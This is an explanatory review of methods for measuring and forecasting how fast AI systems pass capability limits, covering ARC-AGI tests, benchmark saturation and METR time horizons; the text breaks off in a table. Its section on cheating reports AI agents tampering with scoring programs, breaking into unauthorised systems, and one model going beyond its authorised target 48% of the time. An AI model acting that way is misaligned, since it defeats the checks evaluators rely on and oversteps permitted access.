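# How fast AI systems pass stated task limits: measuring, forecasting and planning for the pace

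## What a task limit is and what "rate of progress" can mean

A stated task limit is a task, test score or level of capability that someone has said artificial intelligence (AI) cannot reach, has not reached, or must not reach without a response. For example, a researcher may publish a test and say that machines score far below humans on it, or a company may promise extra security once its models can do a certain kind of work. AI has passed many such limits quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the record from 2023 to 2026 and found that where AI overtook human experts on a well-specified task, it repeatedly went from well below their level to above it in only a year or two. Forecasters, employment planners and regulators all need to estimate which limits AI will pass next, but they often misunderstand one another because "progress" can mean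 several different quantities.

### How developers make, run and test a model

Most of these limits concern general-purpose models, which learn from data to do many kinds of task, such as writing text, answering questions and producing computer code. Each model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes how developers build these models in stages.

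Pretraining comes first and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months, to supply the computing power, or "compute". Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the actual next word. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training. If it gives the actual next word a probability of one half, the loss on that word is ln 2, about 0.69; at one quarter, it is ln 4, about 1.39. The reported loss is an average over a large sample, and lower is better. Some developers report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which would be 2 and 4 in these cases.

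Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model produces outputs, and training rewards those that score as successful. Sometimes people do the scoring, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not reflect any of this later training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

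The later of the two, o3, is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers and so uses extra compute on each question. Developers also surround a model with software that lets it search the web, run programs and keep track of a plan. A model that pursues a goal through many such steps with little supervision is called an agent. During a test, the instructions, tools and software around the model make up the test setup, and the same model can do well in one setup and poorly in another. A claim about what AI can do is therefore about a particular model in a particular setup, with a certain amount of compute.

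A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right, and the frontier at a given date is the best score of any model. The *International AI Safety Report* calls AI ability "jagged" because systems that excel on difficult tests still fail at some basic tasks. It also warns that benchmark results often overstate practical usefulness, since tests leave out much of what makes real work hard.

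### Three kinds of limit

The limit is often a benchmark's ceiling or the score that human experts achieved on it. When researchers built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, experts with doctoral-level training scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Reasoning models passed the experts within roughly a year, according to Margondai and colleagues. Even with a limit this precise, the date it was passed can depend on how the experts are scored, because their score rises to 74% if one discounts the mistakes they identified themselves.

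Experts also state limits in words, as a claim that AI cannot do some named task. *TheAgentCompany*, which tested AI agents on 175 office tasks in a simulated software firm, found that the best agents completed about 30% of them unaided, and described harder, longer tasks as "beyond the reach of current systems". That claim covers only the systems of its time, but people can easily drop the word "current" when they repeat it. A forecast is a softer claim about a limit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. Claims of this kind seldom specify in advance whether joint work with people counts.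 If mathematicians and an AI system produced a proof together, whether AI had solved the problem or had helped people to solve it would depend on how one reads the survey question.

The limits with the most direct consequences are in rules and company policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework under which specific dangerous capabilities trigger stricter safety measures. Anthropic's policy also contains a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that overall capability be advancing, or be about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI's automation of research be a plausible cause. In a securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the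 threshold. After reading an investigation of the company by METR, a research group that tests AI models, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

Some proposals set limits on something easier to measure than capability, such as training compute. Sarma and colleagues consider compute limits crude because the same compute can yield different abilities and developers can game the number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a common measure for safety standards across developers. The difficulty is that a limit based on pretraining loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as nearly the same model.

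The evidence needed to show that AI has passed a limit depends on the limit. One verified success refutes the claim that AI cannot do a task, even if the model fails the next nine attempts. Comparing a model with a human benchmark score requires the model's average over the whole test. Anthropic's threshold is harder to assess than either, because nobody can directly observe how fast the research would have gone without AI.

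### Four quantities behind the word "pace"

People who say that AI is moving fast may be thinking of the date when AI passed a limit. That date depends on where someone set the limit as well as on how AI was progressing. Suppose the frontier rises by 10 points a year on some scale. It passes limits at 105 and 106 about five weeks apart, and if the next limit is at 116, it passes that one a year later. Newspapers would report a burst of progress and then a lull, although the frontier rose at a constant rate.

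Speed is how far the frontier moves in a given time, and it can only be stated relative to a particular scale. That scale has to keep working after models have outgrown older tests. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, combines many of them into a single index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Other researchers track the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, and express speed as the time this length takes to double.

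Rate of progress can also mean acceleration, or how the speed itself changes. Epoch AI reports that the top ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This does not mean that models learn to do new tasks seven times as fast, because nobody has a fixed way to convert loss into tasks. Anthropic's threshold also concerns acceleration, specifically a doubling of speed, so a company could in principle reach extraordinary capabilities at a constant pace and never meet it.

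The spread of AI through the economy is separate from progress in its capabilities. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. Productivity gains across American manufacturing took two to four decades to arrive after factories began to adopt electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Still, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right.

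### How steady progress looks on a single test

Of these quantities, speed is the one that a single benchmark distorts most. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simple formula to connect a model's ability with its score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the score is 50%. The slope α reflects how widely the tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large and the score rises steeply over a narrow range of ability.

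The table applies the formula, with α = 1, to five invented models released a year apart. Ability rises by 2 points each year. The easier test has a difficulty of 6 and the harder one a difficulty of 10.

| Model | Year | Ability | Score, easier test | Gain on the year before | Score, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2% | – | 0% |
| B | 2 | 4 | 12% | 10 points | 0% |
| C | 3 | 6 | 50% | 38 points | 2% |
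| D | 4 | 8 | 88% | 38 points | 12% |
| E | 5 | 10 | 98% | 10 points | 50% |

AI improves at a constant speed here, but either test viewed alone would suggest that the speed changes. Scores on the easier test follow an S-curve, which looks like slow progress, then a breakthrough in years 3 and 4, then a slowdown in year 5. Scores on the harder test seem to show no progress for years, then a take-off, also in year 5.

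Scores flatten at the top because easy tasks stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how the share of tasks that still carry information shrinks as a benchmark ages. Eventually the benchmark saturates, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models from each other. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. In the table, the 10 points between models D and E represent as much added ability as the 38 points between C and D.

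The curve also affects when systems pass a limit. If ability rose smoothly between releases, the frontier would pass 65% on the easier test about four months after model C and 74% about six months after it. Those are the two expert scores on GPQA, and choosing one over the other as the limit for this invented test would move the announcement by about ten or eleven weeks.

Scores on real benchmarks rarely run from 0% to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing earns 25%, so the curve starts there and its midpoint is 62.5%. Mistakes in the answer key lower the highest score a model can be expected to reach. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted curves to the best scores over time and found that results on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, were levelling off at 94%. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of MMLU's questions have errors in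 their official answers. That would account for a ceiling near 94%, so a model that levels off there may have no room left to improve on the test.

### Where AI stands in December 2026, and what people dispute

The leading models now work as agents on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), drawing on METR's measurements, reports that models completed 4-minute software tasks about half the time in March 2024 and 12-hour tasks about half the time in February 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a further rapid rise in the abilities that matter for AI research.

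People disagree about how to describe the path to this point and whether the figures carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks inside those companies than extrapolations from benchmarks suggest. People who accept the benchmarks describe the path in three competing ways.

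One is that progress is stalling, or soon will. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's task lengths and predicted a plateau in the near future without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. Its curve fitted the data better than METR's exponential did, but it also had more adjustable parameters, which make a good fit easier. The paper appeared in February, and the rise that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is hard to reconcile with a plateau that had already begun.

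Another answer is that progress is steady. The main evidence is the straight line that Epoch AI finds in its index since September 2024, though the index rose more slowly before then.

The remaining answer is that progress comes in bursts. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist argued that the pace of progress roughly doubled once for OpenAI's models, in 2024, and once for Anthropic's, in late 2025, with nearly straight trend lines before and after each jump. On that reading, Anthropic's jump may be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year late. By contrast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, rely on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and on METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.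 If that is right, this burst could help cause the next one, and they expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

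## Deciding whether a limit has been passed

People who disagree about the pace of progress often also disagree about when a limit was passed, because the date depends on what counts as passing. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same test. Both scores were correct, but they came from different test setups, and which one counts depends on what one wants to know.

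Anyone who wants a verdict that others can check should fix five things before seeing any scores:

1. The task set: which version of the test, and whether it uses public questions or ones that the organisers keep hidden.
2. The test setup: what tools, memory and instructions the model gets.
3. The spending allowed, in money or computing time.
4. The human comparison group, which might be the average tester, a typical successful one or a panel of experts.
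5. The success rate: a single success, an average over the whole test, or a set share of repeated attempts.

The next step is to check for leaked answers, mistakes in the answer key and cheating. The score is worth comparing with the limit only after these checks.

### ARC-AGI-1 and 2: spending and the human score

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Scores rose slowly at first. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved 20% of the hidden tasks, and that the best score was still about 34% in early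 2024, although developers had by then scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold.

Late in 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 a task and 88% at about $20,000 a task. The foundation's grand prize required 85%, so the preview beat that mark only if one allows spending about $20,000 on a puzzle that takes a person about 30 seconds. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

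ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each task. In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% as noise. ARC Prize reported in December that the best commercial model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a review of the model.

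The foundation also holds a contest for systems that run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams scored above 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. The entry used a freely available language model, shrunk to fit on four graphics chips, and had twelve hours to write and test small programs for the puzzles.

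GPT-5.5 had passed a limit of "85% by any model" by April 2026, if one accepts OpenAI's own figure, which the directory TAAFT's *ARC-AGI-2* page lists as exactly 85.0%. A limit of "85% by a system that runs offline on modest hardware" was passed in the contest whose results came out that December.

Like the spending, the human score is not fixed, because it depends on how it is calculated. The organisers say that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, meaning that at least two testers solved each task. The figure had to be 100% because they had removed every task that fewer than two people solved. Averaged over the tasks, 75% of human attempts succeeded. A model scoring 80% would have done better than a typical tester but worse than the panel as a whole.

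### ARC-AGI-3: the test setup

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of simple games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, sets out a score that depends on the number of moves as well as on finishing. For each level that a model completes:

level score = (human moves / model's moves)²

The human baseline for each level is the number of moves taken by a mid-ranking tester among those who finished it. A model that needs twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer moves than the baseline.

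Because of the squaring, the total is not the share of games solved. A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than the human baseline, or by finishing only some levels, but very efficiently.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched, the leading models from four developers scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to how the official setup handled memory. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

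OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between companies fair. The foundation has published both kinds of score since September.

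ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both of GPT-6 Astra's scores. The model scored 62.7% in one setup at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% in the other at lower effort. At maximum effort, it scored 98.6% in the second setup. Higher spending does not explain the difference between the setups, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

Other models show similar gaps. Faisal reports scores of 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 49.8% and 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard setup, at 81.2%.

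Some high scores come mostly from the setup rather than the model. Before the launch, researchers who had seen three of the games built setups that they hoped would carry over to others. One of these raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0.0% on a further one. The setup behind Astra's 99.9%, by contrast, manages the model's memory and contains no advice about the games. It is the better guide to what people can get the system to do, while the standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models.

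The table gives the verdict in early December 2026 under five rules that a careful person could have written down in March.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Any model scores 99%, in any setup without advice about the games | Passed in September (GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%) |
| Any model scores 85% on the standard setup | Not passed (best score 81.2%) |
| A model needs fewer moves than the human number on nine levels in ten | Passed in September (GPT-6 Astra, 96% of levels, adapted setup) |
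| A model beats the average human tester on the standard setup | Probably passed in September (62.7% against about 48%) |
| An offline system scores 85% in the foundation's contest | Not passed (winning score 72.56%) |

OpenAI estimated the 48% from records of people playing. If it refers to the public games, people's average on the hidden games is probably lower, since the foundation made those harder for people as well.

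Even the foundation changed its position. In March it planned to keep provider-specific help out of its official scores. In September it wrote that Astra "clears this bar", though it still held that a future AGI should manage the games on the standard setup.

### Leaked answers, wrong keys and cheating

A high score means little if the answers were in the model's training data. The usual defence is to keep the test questions hidden. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, explains that the foundation publishes top scores only for hidden tasks. Hiding the tasks does not fully solve the problem, because each score still gives entrants a small hint about which changes to their systems worked. Four ARC-AGI-1 contests reused the same 100 hidden tasks and, by Chollet and colleagues' estimate, gave entrants about 10,000 scores on them.

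Training on large numbers of similar puzzles is harder to detect. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model wrote in its reasoning that green was 3 and magenta was 6. ARC-AGI files use these codes, but the prompt included neither the codes nor the name of the test. In *ARC-AGI-3* the foundation takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, so it deliberately made the 110 hidden games unlike the 25 public ones. To show that a public score proves nothing, it also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

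Another check is to rebuild the test from new material. *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy noze, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, but 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. The model could have seen the original answers in training, but the new questions could also be harder. Running an older model on both versions would help separate these explanations, if its training data ended before the original vulnerabilities became public.

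Mistakes in the answer key lower scores. MMLU's key has so many errors that a model could pass a limit of 95% only by cheating. The practical remedy is to have experts recheck the questions that all the best models get "wrong".

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, can understate or overstate a model's ability. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks that models often fail have checks that reject working solutions. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code a model had seen in training.

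Cheating matters more as models become agents, because an agent with tools can look up an answer, tamper with the scoring program or break into a system it isn't authorised to touch. METR encounters cheating on its long software tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of what models do when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Because rates can differ so much between models, someone has to read the records of a run before accepting its score, especially if the score is perfect.

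### When a test no longer separates the best models

A benchmark without any of these faults can still stop being a useful measure. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the test allows. If the scores are that close but well below the maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated. Five models bunched at 30% would be an example, and a new kind of model might spread the scores out again. A benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models reach human level, because their scores can keep separating above the human score.

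The researchers measure saturation with the index e^(−R²). R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores, divided by the gap's standard error, which is the variation to expect from chance. The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap, and values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation.

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88%. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions by its square root, here 100, so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the results. The calculation is then:

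standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.044

R = 0.02 / 0.044 ≈ 0.45, and the index ≈ 0.81

That is high saturation. If the two scores were 30% and 28%, the index would be even higher, about 0.91, although the models would fail most of the questions. The index therefore tests only the first condition. Akhtar and colleagues found high values on 29 of 60 language benchmarks, but some of those may have stagnated rather than saturated.

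The square root has a large effect on the index. Counting all 10,000 questions lowers the standard error in the example to 0.0044 and the index to practically zero. When the researchers made this change across their data, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of benchmarks remained in the same category. The claim that one benchmark is more saturated than another is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

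A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

Hidden questions made no visible difference to how well benchmarks held up, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them, so this is weak evidence against hiding questions. Tests written by experts held up better than others of similar age. The researchers gave ARC-AGI as an example, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since come within five points of a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2.

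### Why the lifespan of a test is a poor speedometer

The table shows how far the best scores on six benchmarks have risen, and in how many months.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (2020) | 90.2% (2025) | about 55 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 20% (2020) | 88% (December 2024) | about 55 |
| GPQA | 39% (late 2023) | above the experts' 65% (about a year later) | about 12 |
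| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (early 2025) | 44.7% (April 2026) | about 14 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | 18 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 100%, adapted setup (November 2026) | 8 |

The scores for MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor with questions from many subjects, come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fits a curve to the best scores up to December 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. That curve levels off at 92%.

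Two other well-known tests do not fit in such a table. Gains on SWE-bench Verified are hard to interpret because of the test's faults. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI reported 98% on Tier 4 in September 2026, but that score is for a second version of the problems and is not directly comparable with a launch score from the first.

The drop from 55 months to eight in the last column does not prove acceleration, because designers choose where each test starts. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) advise aiming for a test on which the best models initially score between 0.1% and 10%, and consider one that starts at 80% already useless. They also cite a stricter rule from Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, that questions should be so hard that models three times as good would still score zero.

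The formula that links ability with score shows how much this choice matters, even when AI progresses at the same speed. Suppose the frontier rises by 2 points of ability a year and the slope α is 1. If the best model scores 10% when the test comes out, the frontier reaches 90% in 2.2 years. If the best model scores 0.1%, reaching 90% takes about 4.6 years. Doubling α, which means making the tasks more alike in difficulty, halves both times.

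ARC-AGI-3 lasted the shortest time of any test in the table, even though it had the lowest starting score, which by itself would suggest it would last longest. Faster progress may well be part of the reason. But the squared score hid partial success at the beginning, the setup changed along the way, and no model had reached 90% on the standard setup after eight months. Separating these causes requires a scale that stays the same across tests.

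Selection also affects which tests people hear about. Lee observes that AI companies stopped reporting MMLU scores once the scores levelled off. The tests in the news at any moment are mostly ones that models still partly fail, so a casual reader can conclude both that AI breaks every record and that it always has far to go.

### Limits stated in words

Verbal claims leave most of the five choices open, and people have argued over the consequences since the 1960s. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND, that no program could yet play even amateur chess. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess.

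AI researchers treated the defeat as a refutation. Dreyfus answered that the remark described the programs of 1965 and was not a prediction. The event Simon predicted happened about thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, so each side could claim to have been partly right.

GPT-6 Astra set off a similar argument. OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on the 99.9%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, had already objected in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that enthusiasts were committing the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

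After the launch, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and claimed vindication because it appeared to build symbolic models of the games, an approach Marcus had urged for nearly a decade. Marcus still expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The same dispute had followed o3's result on ARC-AGI-1, when *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was subtitled "OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI". The foundation had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI, so on that point at least it had fixed its rule in advance.

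The foundation was less careful elsewhere. In March 2026 it wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough "to produce paradigm-shifting innovation are still well outside our reach". In November Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to Faisal, the foundation thinks such results show AI working exhaustively through problems that people have already formalised. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is to target what it calls the invention gap.

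Nobody had said in March what would count as a paradigm-shifting innovation, so the claim cannot now be shown to be right or wrong. Perhaps a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not count. It is useful to ask anyone who makes such a claim which specific result, from which kind of system, would change their mind.

### Open problems in mathematics

Using a famous open problem as the limit avoids many of these difficulties. There is no known answer to leak, every human who has tried has failed, and experts or a computer can check a proof. But there is no partial score, so a chart of AI's progress on the Riemann hypothesis would have shown zero until November 2026 and given no warning. Scores on problems with known answers gave an indirect warning, since GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath two months earlier, but they could not show which open problem AI would solve next.

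The wording of the limit matters even in this case. If joint work counts, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, the Riemann hypothesis, fourteen years before the 2040 date in the survey of experts. Deciding whether AI met a limit that requires it to work alone would depend on how much of the proof came from Alpöge.

A solved problem also doesn't show how often AI succeeds. Developers announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they fail to solve. To learn how often AI can prove a major theorem, someone would have to publish a list of open problems in advance, give a model the same time and money for each, and count how many it solves.

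## Measuring pace by the length of tasks

METR measures how often models succeed on a fixed list of software tasks and how long each task takes a skilled person. Human time provides a common scale for tasks from different tests, whereas a score of 40% on one test can't be compared directly with 60% on another. This scale can outlast any single test, as long as someone keeps supplying longer tasks.

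The resulting measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which a model has a given chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, not to how long a model can work alone, though people often read it that way. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each do one.

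### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method, which has six steps.

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 included 66 single steps lasting 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, took from a minute to 30 hours. The last seven were eight-hour research problems in machine learning.
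2. Time skilled people on the tasks. The researchers used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. Run each model several times on every task, about eight times in the original work and six now, and mark each run as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, the pass mark is a level that people reached.
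4. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. Read off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.
6. Plot the horizons of the frontier models against their release dates and fit a straight line to the logarithms.

The curve in step 4 is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The formula has the same shape as the one that links a model's ability to its benchmark score, but the difficulty of a task comes from timing people, while the usual method infers it from how models perform.

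Setting p to 80% gives the other horizon:

h₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/β)

The line in step 6 is ln h = a + b × (release date), and the doubling time is ln 2 / b.

Many tasks belong to families of similar ones, and a large family could dominate the result. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time on a new random sample of families, tasks and runs. The middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval.

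### What GPT-5's horizon implies

METR published two horizons for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives them as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve. An 80% chance means that success is four times as likely as failure, so:

β × ln(137 / 25) = ln 4

β = 1.386 / 1.701 ≈ 0.815

For an eight-hour task, which is 480 minutes long:

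p = 1 / (1 + (480 / 137)^0.815) ≈ 0.26

The table gives the predictions for other lengths.

| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

Success declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon. Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. By this estimate, in August 2025 the model would have completed a day's programming work about one time in four. AI could therefore sometimes do such work, but not reliably enough for most employers.

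The prediction for 40 hours is less certain than the others because no task in the suite was that long. All the predictions also depend on the choice of curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compared it with a model in which the chance of success falls exponentially with the time a human needs. The two approaches ranked AI models in much the same order and gave similar horizons, but they can still give different results for individual tasks. If GPT-5's chance of success halved with every 137 minutes of human work, it would have a 9% chance of completing an eight-hour task instead of 26%, and its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 25.

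A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and a model often gets the same result each time it repeats a task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's data on 26 models. When a model tried a task repeatedly, the results were all successes or all failures 83% of the time. That figure would be about 60% if each run were an independent draw at the predicted odds. An employer who gives a failed task back to the same model will therefore often get another failure. Much of what makes a task hard for AI has little to do with how long it takes a person.

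The 80% horizon needs more caution than the 50% one. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that the curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. Suppose GPT-5 had done better on the longest tasks and equally well on the others, and the new fit had a 50% horizon of 150 minutes and a β of 0.7. Its 80% horizon would then fall from 25 minutes to 21, although the model had become more capable. A 2026 reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. If it is right, the slope in the worked example and the 26% are also wrong. The reanalysis also finds that several shapes of growth curve fit METR's 50% horizons about equally well.

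People who want to have AI work unsupervised would rather know the 99% horizon. The GPT-5 curve puts it at about 29 seconds, but that estimate is unreliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could change the estimate completely.

### Three versions and their doubling times

A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year, so small differences between short doubling times make a large difference over a year. METR has released three main versions of its measurement.

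| Version | Tasks | Models | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170, up to 30 hours long | 12 frontier models, 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 228, including 31 of 8 hours or more | 14, of which 11 were at the frontier | 4.3 months since 2023 | 6.9 times |
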